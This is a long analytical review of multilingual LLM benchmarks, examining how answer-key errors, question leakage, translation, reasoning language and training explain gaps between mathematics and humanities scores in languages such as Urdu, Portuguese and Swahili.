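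Questions with figures can widen or narrow the gap between humanities and mathematics scores. Leaving them out, as INCLUDE and Alvorada-Bench do, probably raises mathematics scores and so makes a humanities lead look smaller. UrduMMLU has a similar bias because its researchers removed exam questions that annotators had flagged for referring to a missing diagram.

Replacing a picture with a description often makes a question harder, and if the description omits a length or an angle, the model may be unable to solve it. Santos and colleagues found that models scored lower on BLUEX v2 questions with images (7.69 out of 10) than on those without (8.23), but this gap may have another cause, because the two groups contain different questions. The gap was smaller for leading models that can process images, but that ability can't explain their advantage, since they too received only text. They may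 be better at difficult questions.

A description can also make a question easier, for example by stating the values shown in a graph. This is more likely in BLUEX v2, because the model that wrote the descriptions was also given the questions. *Sabiá-2* and Locatelli and colleagues used the descriptions that the exam board provides for candidates who can't see the images. These are probably a fairer substitute, because the board has to give those candidates enough information without doing the task for them.

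Errors in the answer key lower the scores of strong models most. If 5% of the keyed answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 95%, while one that guesses at random loses nothing on average. A subject with more key errors will therefore seem harder for the best models. Literature and grammar probably have more disputed answers than mathematics, where anyone can check the calculation, so these errors are more likely to lower the humanities score than the mathematics score.

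Wrong answers in the key are less of a concern for Brazil, where official keys exist and the exam board annuls faulty questions, than for UrduMMLU, which takes some of its answers from exam-preparation websites. While removing near-duplicates, Tabassum and colleagues found at most 1,536 groups of nearly identical questions and discarded the 820 groups that had conflicting answers. Not every conflict was an error, because changing one name can turn a question into a different one with a different answer. But there were enough conflicts to suspect that some of the questions without duplicates also have wrong answers.

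### Leaked questions

Models may also have seen some of the questions in training. This would affect the gap only if it happened more, or helped more, in one subject than in another. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) looked for leaks in MMLU by searching the web for 513 of its questions, nine from each subject. It counted a question as leaked if the search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer.

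By this measure, 13.8% of the questions had leaked. The rate was 18.1% in science and mathematics and 10.3% in the humanities. If leaks raise scores, they would raise mathematics scores more and hide part of any humanities lead. But the difference of about 8 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 16. Half of the leaked humanities questions came from one subject, philosophy, where six of the nine questions had leaked.

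Reddy and Karmakar estimate that leaks add 5.4 points to science scores and 3.0 to humanities scores. They calculated these gains rather than measuring them, multiplying a model accuracy for each category by its leak rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so a higher leak rate produces a larger estimate when accuracies are similar. Even if the estimates are right, leaks would change the subject gap by less than 3 points.

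The results of their second experiment don't fit the idea that mathematics benefits most. GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions to describe people and concepts instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models fell by 5.1 points in mathematics, 2.1 in history and 19.8 in both law and ethics. A model that had memorised the original wording should do worse after this change, but so might one that found the rewritten questions harder to understand. These differences are imprecise because there were only about 17 questions per subject.

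In a third experiment, the models had to fill in a missing word or wrong answer option. The researchers flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised on average, with the highest rate in science. That figure is probably much too high, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the question.

None of this shows how often questions from Brazilian, Turkish or Pakistani exams have leaked. Reddy and Karmakar tested only English questions from one old, widely copied benchmark, and finding a question online doesn't prove that a developer trained on it. A native exam has its own preparation sites and published solutions, which may cover its subjects differently.

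Santos and colleagues offer a limited check for leaked exams in Brazil. The models in BLUEX v2 did no better on the 2022 and 2023 exams than on those from 2024 and 2025, as they might have if the older exams had leaked more. But the newest models may have seen all four years in training, in which case their scores would show no gap between older and newer exams. The researchers also combined all subjects when comparing years, so they could have missed a leak confined to mathematics or history.

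## Whether the language of the question lowers mathematics scores

Testing a model in only one language can't show whether that language lowers its mathematics score. A model that scores 20 points lower in mathematics than in history on a Portuguese exam might have the same gap on the same exam in English. To find out, researchers have to ask the same questions in both languages and compare the gaps.

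### Comparing the gap in two languages

Let H be a model's accuracy on humanities questions and M its accuracy on quantitative ones, in some language L and in English (E). The effect of the language on the subject gap is

D = (H_L − M_L) − (H_E − M_E)

D also equals (M_E − M_L) − (H_E − H_L), which is the number of points a model loses in mathematics when the questions are in the other language instead of English, minus the number it loses in the humanities. If a model loses ten points in both, the gap between its subject scores is the same as in English, so D is zero. Because the questions are the same in both languages, differences in difficulty between the mathematics and humanities exams largely cancel out.

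*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) is a small parallel dataset of 11 mathematics and 14 reading questions in 43 languages, including English. The questions are all multiple choice, without images, and come from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds with official translations that experts check against each other. Reading stands in for the humanities here. Each model answered every question five times in each language, so its score in one language comes from 125 answers.

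With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% in both English and Turkish, so its gap was zero in both languages and D is zero. The same holds for Finnish, Georgian, Hebrew, Portuguese and Swedish. But perfect scores also mean the questions were too easy to reveal a small effect.

In Greek the model scored 88%, with 15 wrong answers. If all 15 were in mathematics, its mathematics score was 73% and D is 27 points. If all 15 were in reading, D is −21 points. An overall score for each language isn't enough to calculate D. Sapenov and Savelka plot the scores by subject for each language but don't tabulate them. They report that mathematics and reading scores were barely related across languages, with a correlation of 0.21 for Claude and −0.32 for GPT-5.1. If a model were generally weaker in some languages, both scores should have been lower in those languages.

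### PISA questions in 43 languages

Averaged over all languages and effort settings, Claude scored 85.1% in mathematics and 98.0% in reading, while GPT-5.1 scored 82.4% and 95.0%. Both models therefore scored about 13 points lower in mathematics. The mathematics questions may simply be harder, and the averages include settings in which GPT-5.1 answered without reasoning.

Reasoning made more difference than language did. GPT-5.1 averaged 78.9% without reasoning and 95.7% with high effort, a rise of about 17 points. Without reasoning, its best and worst languages were only 11 points apart, and English, at 76.8%, was below average by about half a question. With high effort, it would have averaged 90% in mathematics even if all its errors had been there, so its mathematics average was at most 10 points below its average on the rest of the exam.

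The equivalent figures for Claude, 87.5% and 96.6%, don't measure the effect of reasoning. Opus 4.5 can't run with reasoning switched off, so Sapenov and Savelka used a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, for that setting. They also told Haiku to write its reasoning before the answer, and it produced about 525 tokens per question, compared with 11 for GPT-5.1.

The main limitation is that the study has only 11 mathematics questions. Each is worth 9 points, and asking each one five times doesn't make the sample of questions larger. The study also covers only two model families, and the questions have been public for years. It is good evidence against a large penalty that applies to every language except English, but it can't show whether Greek or Kazakh lowers mathematics scores by a few points more than reading scores.

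### University mathematics in Spanish and Persian

Larger sets of paired questions exist for mathematics and engineering alone. They measure how much a question's language lowers scores in quantitative subjects, which is half of D. On the UNED exams, models had already scored similarly in mathematics in Spanish and English. For *AI4Math*, a harder test, Peñaloza Perez, Lopez Orozco and colleagues (2025) had Latin American students write 105 university-level problems in Spanish, then machine-translated them into English and checked the translations. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved when given only the problem and when also told to explain its answer step by step.

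| Model | Spanish | English | Spanish, step by step | English, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 76.2 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.6 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.4 | 38.1 | 40.0 | 36.2 |

Only one of the twelve differences between languages was statistically significant, and it favoured Spanish. GPT-4o scored 13 points higher in Spanish on the bare problems, but 9 points lower in Spanish when it had to explain its answers. The 13-point difference is probably mostly noise, because each condition ran only once and the difference would not be significant after a correction for all twelve comparisons.

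The answer key also contains errors. One sample question asks for the total area of two squares inscribed in a semicircle of diameter 10. The printed answer is 40, but the semicircle's area is only about 39.3. Another asks for the heaviest cylinder that can be cut from a sphere. The printed answer is about 53% of the sphere's weight, but the correct answer is about 58%. These errors affect both languages, so they matter less for the comparison than for the scores themselves.

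Results are similar in Persian, which is further from English and has its own script. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering from 2024 and 2025. A bilingual engineer translated each question, and the formulas were identical in both versions. GPT-5 scored 79.2% in Persian and 80.6% in English. Across the four models, the difference ranged from 0.2 points in favor of Persian for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2.5 points in favor of English for Grok 4. For every model except Grok 4, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Including a figure in the question had a much larger effect than language, lowering scores by 11 to 29 points.

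Total scores were similar in English and Persian, but each model got some questions right in only one language. GPT-5 got 34 right only in English and 28 right only in Persian, and across the models these questions made up between 14% and 20% of the total. Some of these differences may not be due to language, because each model answered each version only once and might have changed its answer if asked again in English. All the models also had web access through a commercial search service. If they found published answers, this could have hidden a real difference between the languages.

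### Languages with less training text

Spanish and Persian both have plenty of text online. To test a wider range of languages, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate 11,829 questions from the harder version of MMLU into 28 other languages for *MMLU-ProX*, and professional translators checked samples. The table shows overall accuracy in per cent for five of the 36 models tested. The prompts included worked examples, and the models could write out their steps.

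| Model | English | Portuguese | Urdu | Swahili | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 75.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 80.7 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 70.8 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 43.2 |
| o4-mini | 73.7 | 74.1 | 72.0 | 66.9 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.7 | 61.4 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 28.5 |

These models scored only slightly lower in Portuguese. GPT-4.1's score fell by 2.8 points. About 44% of the questions are in science and mathematics, so even if the whole drop had come from those subjects, the score there would have fallen by only about 6 points. Godoy's models scored 31 points lower in mathematics than in the human sciences on the Brazilian exams, and Portuguese itself is very unlikely to explain much of that gap.

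The losses in Wolof, a West African language, are much larger. *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya with little digital text. OpenAI's o1 answered 92.8% of 500 MMLU questions correctly in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama.

Neither study reports accuracy by subject within each language, so neither gives D directly. A rough estimate is possible for one small model, Qwen3-4B, because *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on only the science and mathematics questions from a short version of MMLU-ProX. The next table compares the points Qwen3-4B lost relative to English on those questions with the points it lost on the full benchmark.

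| Language | Science and mathematics | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| German | −0.8 (a gain) | 2.3 |
| Japanese | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Bengali | 2.4 | 11.4 |
| Telugu | 5.9 | 12.9 |
| Swahili | 23.4 | 34.8 |

In all five languages, the model lost fewer points in science and mathematics than overall. It must therefore have lost more in the remaining subjects, such as law and history, which would make D negative. On these figures, when a language has little training text, scores fall sharply in mathematics and further in the humanities. One would expect this if scientific knowledge carries over between languages more easily than other knowledge.

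The estimate is weak because the two groups used different prompts and question sets. Xuan and colleagues' scores for Qwen3-4B are also lower in Chinese than in Hindi, which suggests that some of the lost points came from unreadable answers. Translation errors can distort the comparison too. A machine translation into Latvian turned the answer option "Not wrong, wrong" into "Not wrong, Not wrong". Etori and colleagues report that such errors affected about 6% of the questions and widened the gap between English and Latvian by 2 points. These options come from a set of questions about moral judgement, so the errors affected scores in the humanities.

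### When the test creates the language gap

A faulty test can easily look like a weakness in the model, as happened with MGSM, a set of 250 school word problems in English and ten other languages. When MGSM came out in 2022, the best models still did much worse outside English. By 2025, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French, which is surprising because there is so much French training text.

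Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, traced the gap between English and French scores to errors in the marking program and the translations. The program misread numbers in the French format, which uses a comma for decimals and a dot for thousands. Fixing this raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. The gap fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, equivalent to three questions.

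Other languages had similar faults. A German version asked how many girls were in the scouts, while the English version asked how many were not. Gemma 3 27B first scored 45.2% in Bengali, largely because it wrote its answers in Bengali numerals. After the corrections, it scored 91.2%. Some smaller models still scored lower in other languages than in English. On the corrected set, the open model GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

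### Longer text and other languages in the reasoning

Language can also affect a model through the number of tokens it needs, because models often break words in other languages into more and smaller pieces than English words. Sapenov and Savelka found that Claude needed 2.7 times as many tokens to read the PISA questions in Thai as in English, and wrote twice as many in its replies. The Thai questions cost 2.2 times as much to run, and accuracy was 5 points lower. For GPT-5.1, the questions cost 1.7 times as much in Greek as in German, and accuracy was also 5 points lower.

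In both models, languages that needed more tokens tended to have lower scores. The relationship was moderate, and the extra tokens may not be the cause, because these languages often have less training text as well. Extra tokens are most clearly a problem when researchers limit the length of a reply. If a solution takes 1,500 tokens in English and 3,000 in Thai, a limit of 2,000 cuts off only the Thai one. Such a limit would lower mathematics scores more than history scores, since calculations need more written steps.

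Models don't always reason in the language of the question. An mmPISA-bench researcher who reads Kazakh and Russian noticed that Claude sometimes reasoned in Russian when answering Kazakh questions. One reading question asked which comments in an online forum were relevant to a problem about giving aspirin to a chicken. Claude reasoned in Russian in one run and in Kazakh in another with identical settings, and gave the same answer both times. On a different Kazakh question, it reasoned once in English and once in Kazakh. These few examples don't show whether switching languages helps or harms accuracy.

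### Failing to understand and failing to reason

A model may get a Swahili mathematics problem wrong because it misread the question, or because it understood the question but reasoned badly. To separate these possibilities, Kang and colleagues asked a question in Swahili but started the model's reasoning with the original English version, presented as the model's own understanding. Any improvement should come mainly from removing misunderstandings.

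The researchers used PolyMath, a set of translated mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty, with 125 problems per level and language. Qwen3-4B normally reasons in English whatever the language of the question. These are its scores in per cent over three runs, first without help and then with the English version:

| Language | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 → 95.2 | 74.7 → 74.7 | 53.9 → 54.9 |
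| German | 88.0 → 89.6 | 70.9 → 72.0 | 51.2 → 51.2 |
| Telugu | 69.9 → 87.7 | 64.8 → 70.9 | 40.8 → 50.1 |
| Swahili | 29.3 → 88.0 | 45.6 → 67.5 | 28.8 → 50.4 |

Without help, the model did worse on easy Swahili problems than on medium ones. The easy problems include many of the MGSM word problems, so they probably depend more on reading, while harder problems often contain more notation that looks the same in every language.

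Kang and colleagues also checked whether the model had found the right answer in its reasoning but failed to state it in its reply. They then divided the gap between Swahili and the best language into parts. For the easy problems the calculation is:

1. The total gap is 96.5 − 29.3, or 67.2 points.
2. Supplying the English version adds 58.7 points when the program marks the reply, and 58.4 when it takes the answer from the reasoning. The average, about 58.6, is the part due to misunderstanding.
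3. Taking the answer from the reasoning adds 2.4 points without the English version and 2.1 with it. The average, about 2.3, is the part due to the final reply.
4. The remaining 6.4 points are the part the researchers attribute to reasoning.

Misunderstanding therefore accounts for about 87% of the gap in Swahili. By the same calculation, most of the gap in German comes from reasoning, but that gap is only 8.5 points. The last part is also just what remains after the other two are subtracted, so it could include chance or faulty translations.

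Translation errors could also have affected the Swahili result, because the original English questions would not contain them. A second experiment makes this less likely. When GPT-4.1 translated the Swahili questions into English, Qwen3-4B's score rose to 85.3%, almost as high as with the original English. The Swahili text must therefore have contained nearly all the information needed to solve the problems.

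Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, did the reverse, keeping the question in English and making the model reason in another language. They did this by starting its reasoning with a sentence such as "I will start thinking in Swahili." On medium PolyMath problems, Qwen3-4B scored 53.6% when it reasoned in English, and averaged 44.5% in five widely used languages and 2.0% in Swahili and Telugu. When the question was in Swahili or Telugu and the reasoning in English, it averaged 29.2%. Reasoning in these two languages therefore lowered the score by about 52 points, compared with about 24 for reading the question in them.

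To see what went wrong, the researchers listed the intermediate results in correct English solutions and which results each one depended on. They then used GPT-5.4 to check which of these results the other solutions reached. Solutions in Swahili and Telugu often skipped a result that a later step needed. In one Swahili solution, the model calculated the tax on the original price without working out the discounted price, then repeated itself without finishing. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had the same trouble, and its score fell from 50.4% in English to 12.8% in the two languages.

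The two experiments are compatible, because Kang and colleagues let the model reason in English, while Zhang and colleagues prevented it. When a small model is free to reason in English, it mostly fails on Swahili questions because it misreads them. But a Kenyan pupil who wants to follow the solution in Swahili may get much less accurate mathematics than the score suggests.

Larger models seem to misread less often. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sorted by hand every error that Qwen3-235B-Thinking made on a translated American mathematics competition in 11 languages. Most were mistakes in logic or arithmetic, and in French, Russian and Thai all of them were. On INCLUDE, most errors were wrong or missing facts, including over 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese. These results fit the division between calculation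 and recall better than a problem with language. However, sorting errors doesn't measure how much a language lowers scores, since the model may have failed the same problems in English.

In *PluraMath*, Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) extended PolyMath to 18 languages that have less training text, including Odia, Tatar and Upper Sorbian, and tested 27 reasoning models. The models still did worse in these languages than in widely used ones. But their scores were only weakly related to how well they could translate, whereas Kang and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95 between the two in five small and medium-sized models. Telling the models to reason in English, or translating the questions back into a widely used language, didn't help much.

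The limit on answer length may explain part of the disagreement. Hämmerl and colleagues allowed 2,000 tokens per answer, while Kang and colleagues allowed 32,768. A reasoning model can easily use more than 2,000 tokens on a competition problem, and a better translation of the question won't help if the model hits the limit before reaching the answer.

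## How training affects recall and calculation differently

Reasoning in English can help a model solve a math word problem in Swahili, but it can't help the model name the author of a Swahili poem if the model never read the answer. Only a few documents name the poet, while worked algebra appears in textbooks, websites and computer code in many languages. Training can therefore improve a model's calculation a great deal while barely improving its recall of local facts.

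### The documents behind an answer

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for the training documents that contribute to factual and mathematical answers. The researchers gave each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

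The exact way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. That costs far too much, so the researchers estimated the effect with influence functions:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of its answer, and L for its error in predicting the document. H describes how the total training error curves around θ. A document scores high if learning from it makes the answer more probable.

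The researchers ranked 5 million documents this way for every question. Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, while different documents helped with most of the factual questions. With the smaller model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematics questions. With the larger model, it appeared for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions. Documents showing the method, as code or formulas for calculating a slope, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

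The 5 million documents are only a small sample of the training text, so the models may have relied on rarer documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because documents in the sample contained the answers to many of the arithmetic steps and still didn't rank high. The study also used very easy mathematics and covered only pretraining.

Later work supports the distinction but does not repeat the experiment. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites a tracing study that again links knowledge to memorisation and reasoning to generalisation. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models do better in mathematics, science and coding when they can look up procedures from earlier solutions. This confirms that procedures are useful to models, but not that models normally learn them during pretraining.

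### Facts that stay in one language

Reasoning skills seem to transfer between languages more easily than factual knowledge does. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) separates reasoning tasks into retrieving knowledge and reasoning from information in the question. The second ability transferred well, for example when models checked a sum such as 22 plus 23, but transfer was much weaker when a task depended on facts, such as which animals are dangerous.

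*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tested only factual knowledge, in 31 languages. For each language, annotators took paragraphs from its most visited Wikipedia pages, discarded topics that are famous worldwide and wrote 500 questions with short answers. Translators then translated the questions from the other 30 languages into English, and the English questions into those languages. The best of eleven models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged only 34.4% on the half of the questions used for the main results.

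Most models scored higher when a question was in the language of the place it was about than when it was in English. The average gain was 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Chat models often broke the required answer format in English, which may exaggerate their gains, but the Llama figure comes from a base model that followed the format well.

Models can often recall a fact in one language but not in another, and the difference in average scores understates how often this happens. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered only 46% correctly in both. Combined with its average scores, this implies that out of 100 local questions, it got roughly 20 right in both languages, 15 only in the local language and 8 or 9 only in English.

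Local questions weren't consistently harder than questions translated from English. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on the two kinds differed by as much as 21 points in one direction and 15 in the other, depending on the language, but the average difference was close to zero. The models ranked in the same order on both kinds. As with translated MMLU, a translated test may be good enough to compare models but still give a very inaccurate measure of how much they know in a particular language.

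Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, also found weak transfer, but models usually did best in English, even on facts about other countries. They collected 1,760 facts about nine countries and asked about each fact in seven languages, with four answer options. The questions cover the start years of wars, the birth years of leaders, and the locations of national parks and World Heritage sites. Llama-3-8B chose the right birth year 80% of the time in English but only 29% of the time in Chinese, barely above chance. GPT-4 scored 96% on World Heritage sites in English and 81% in Chinese.

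The conflict with MultiLoKo probably arises because the two studies drew their questions from different sources. Tanwar and colleagues took their lists from English Wikipedia, so every item already had some coverage in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev started from the pages that speakers of each language visit most. A model may recall a fact best in the language in which that fact appeared most often in its training data. However, most of the models in both studies are old, and neither study examined their training data.

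### Poor command of a language can hide local knowledge

A model that does worse on Telugu history in Telugu than in English may lack the facts in Telugu, or it may just be bad at Telugu. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations. (They are a different team from the one that made models reason in Swahili.) They tested 79 models in English and 13 other languages, using shared questions from Global MMLU and local questions mostly from native exams. They had the local questions translated into English and asked native speakers to remove poor translations and questions that needed no local knowledge.

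To put both sets on one scale, the researchers used item response theory in a simpler form than Brazil's exam board does:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

P is the probability of a correct answer, b the difficulty of the question and θ the model's ability. A question keeps the same difficulty in every language, but each model has a separate ability for each combination of question type and language. When a model answers the same question in two languages, b cancels out and only the difference in ability remains. This gives three quantities:

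- The global gap is ability in the local language minus ability in English on shared questions. It measures general command of the language.
- The local gap is the same difference on local questions. It mixes command of the language with access to local facts.
- The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the global gap. A positive value means that the local language gives better access to local facts than the model's general command of it would suggest.

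The averages, grouped by how much text and other data each language has, were:

| Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in Telugu or Nepali falls to about 23% for a shared question but only to 43% for a local one. Models still score higher on local questions in English than in these two languages, which is why the researchers call the advantage masked. In Chinese and French, the penalty is small enough that models on average answer local questions better in those languages than in English. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations.

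The masked advantage applies only to facts about the place where people speak the language. The law and history questions in MMLU-ProX come from an English-language benchmark, so asking them in Swahili gives a model no special access to the relevant facts. The advantage therefore need not contradict the MMLU-ProX estimate, in which Qwen3-4B lost more points outside science than in it when the questions were in Swahili.

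Translation could produce part of the result. The shared questions were first written in English and the local ones in the local language, so anything lost in translation lowers local-language scores on the shared questions and English scores on the local ones. Both effects increase the measured knowledge gap. Removing bad translations reduces the problem, but an acceptable translation can still lose a familiar name or phrase. The formula also doesn't correct for guessing. If the local questions are harder, guessing hides more of the language penalty on them and makes the knowledge gap look larger.

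Comparing models with each other gives better evidence, because they all answered the same translations. Six Chinese models had an average knowledge gap of 1.44 in Chinese, against 0.74 for the other models. Two models from the United Arab Emirates had 1.25 in Arabic, against 0.65, and three French models had 1.05 in French, against 0.75. These groups are small, but training in a region appears to add local knowledge in its language. Two models from a broader European project showed no such advantage across the four European languages tested.

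The effect of extra training in one language is less predictable. All five adapted models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better on local questions in their target language than in English. The Greek and Polish models had a larger knowledge gap than general models, but the Persian and Arabic models had a slightly smaller one. The Persian and Arabic models may have become better at the language without learning much more about the place. A positive knowledge gap doesn't mean that a model knows a lot, because the gap only compares access to knowledge through two languages, and a model can do badly in both.

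### What reinforcement learning can and can't add

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. Rewarding correct solutions can also strengthen habits that help with other problems, such as checking a substitution. Learning the date of one battle doesn't reveal the date of another, so one might expect the same training not to improve recall.

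Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, show that training can improve recall considerably. They rewarded three small models for correct answers to factual questions in English, allowed no written reasoning, and removed test questions about any fact in the training set. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, and the average relative gain was about 27%. On SimpleQA, a set of much more obscure questions, Llama's score fell from 5.4% to 4.7%, and the other two models' scores hardly changed.

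The difference probably depends on what the models had already stored. Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Among questions that a model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, but only 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. With 256 attempts, the untrained model could usually produce the facts that the trained one gave immediately. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to give answers it had already stored.

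Reinforcement learning can help with facts, but it can't do much about a fact the model never learned. Mathematics gains more partly for that reason, and partly because developers have usually applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and similar problems. A model given thousands of rewarded questions about Pakistani history might improve at Pakistani history too, but this is a guess, because Yang and colleagues didn't test local questions in other languages.

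Thinking before answering has a similar limit. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that it helps even with questions about a single fact, both because the extra tokens give the model more computation and because recalling related facts leads it to the right one. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking recovers 40% to 65% of facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly, and only about 5% to 20% of facts it hasn't stored. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. Local facts are often rare, so thinking should help with some of them.

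On harder cultural questions, more thinking has made little difference. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu et al., 2026) tested models on 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, such as which flowers suit a particular festival. GPT-5 scored 37.2% with low reasoning effort and 37.6% with high effort. Claude Opus 4 scored 36.5% with reasoning switched off and 36.7% with 1,024 tokens of it. Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.9% to 44.5%, but with search and only 128 tokens of thinking, it scored 39.3%. The model evidently needed both the missing facts and some thinking to use them. Lin and colleagues removed every question that models solved in all test settings, so the benchmark leaves out the easiest cultural knowledge.

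### An accidental comparison in Urdu

UrduMMLU reports results for one model with and without reasoning because of an inconsistency in the test. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reasoned only when the instructions were in Urdu. With reasoning, its score rose from 88.8% to 96.2% in science and mathematics, but only from 57.0% to 58.0% in the humanities.

The language of the instructions changed at the same time, but that made little difference for most large models. GPT-5.4 was an exception, gaining 3.4 points overall. Qwen3.6-27B is the closest comparison because it comes from the same family and ran with the same settings both times. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first with English instructions and then with Urdu ones.

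| Subject | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reasoning off → on | Qwen3.6-27B, settings unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86.6 → 96.9 | 89.6 → 88.9 |
| Biology | 86.3 → 95.9 | 86.6 → 88.8 |
| Economics | 78.5 → 89.7 | 78.7 → 81.5 |
| Pakistan studies | 68.5 → 82.7 | 66.6 → 67.2 |
| Islamic studies | 79.1 → 81.8 | 75.3 → 75.6 |
| Urdu language | 62.7 → 64.3 | 62.1 → 61.4 |
| Urdu literature | 46.1 → 46.0 | 45.5 → 45.5 |
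| Psychometrics | 41.1 → 43.2 | 47.6 → 43.8 |

Pakistan studies gained 14 points with reasoning, even though the headline figures suggest that reasoning helps calculation and not local knowledge. Mathematics gained less, but it had only 13 points left to gain. Biology, where most questions probably test recall, also improved by almost 10 points.

A better explanation is that reasoning before answering let the model recall facts it had already learned from English text. That would help with biology and Pakistan studies but not much with Urdu literature. Tabassum and colleagues don't publish the model's reasoning, so they can't confirm this.

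Psychometrics is hard for every account to explain, because its questions are multi-step puzzles, yet reasoning gained the model only four more correct answers. The comparison shows how much reasoning helps a model that can already use it. It doesn't directly show the effect of reinforcement learning, because both runs used the same trained model.

### Qwen, Gemma and Llama

Models of similar size can have different strengths. On UrduMMLU with English instructions, Qwen3-8B beat Gemma-2-9B by 11 points in mathematics and 9 in physics, but trailed it by 7 in Pakistan studies and 10 in Urdu literature. Similarly, Qwen3.6-27B beat Llama-3.3-70B in mathematics but trailed it in Pakistan studies. In both pairs, the model that was better at mathematics was worse at another subject, which suggests that the scores don't all reflect one general ability.

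The division between Qwen and Gemma doesn't hold for their newer models. Gemma-4-31B scored higher than Qwen3.6-27B in both science and mathematics (93.3% against 90.5%) and the humanities (63.8% against 56.1%), though its lead was still larger in the humanities. The obvious explanation is a different mix of pretraining text, and the results for Chinese, Arabic and French models also support it. But the families also differ in size, age and later training, and Tabassum and colleagues compared only their scores.

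### What the next models should show

If missing text is what limits local knowledge, scores in Urdu literature should rise mainly in models whose developers add more Urdu literary text, or in models that can search for it. More thinking should help little, so a large gain from thinking alone would count against this explanation. Gemini-3.5-Flash already scores 80%, 17 points above any other model, so high scores are possible. Finding out whether Google trained it on more Urdu text would be more informative than another round of scores.

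The claim that methods carry over between languages is easier to test. A developer could give a model extra mathematics training only in English, then test it in Urdu and Turkish while letting it reason in English. If the claim is right, its scores in those languages should rise by nearly as much as its English scores. If they didn't, even after the developer supplied an English version of each question, the methods would not have carried over.

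Suppose instead that models have stored many local facts but can't recall them. Rewarding correct answers about local history should then improve answers to history questions outside the training set, and models should increasingly give the same answer in every language. Researchers could check for stored facts before this training by sampling a few hundred answers in both the local language and English. If the right answer almost never appears, rewarding the model is unlikely to help much, and it probably needs to be trained on new text.

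If Telugu and Nepali have a masked advantage, models should start to answer local questions better in these languages than in English as their command of them improves. This already happens in Chinese and French. Zhang and colleagues would be wrong about Nepali if the penalty on shared questions disappeared and English still gave better answers about Nepal. Their explanation would also be in doubt if the knowledge gap vanished once the shared questions were written in Nepali first and then translated into English, because much of the advantage would then have come from translation.

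## What an overall score hides and how to report it

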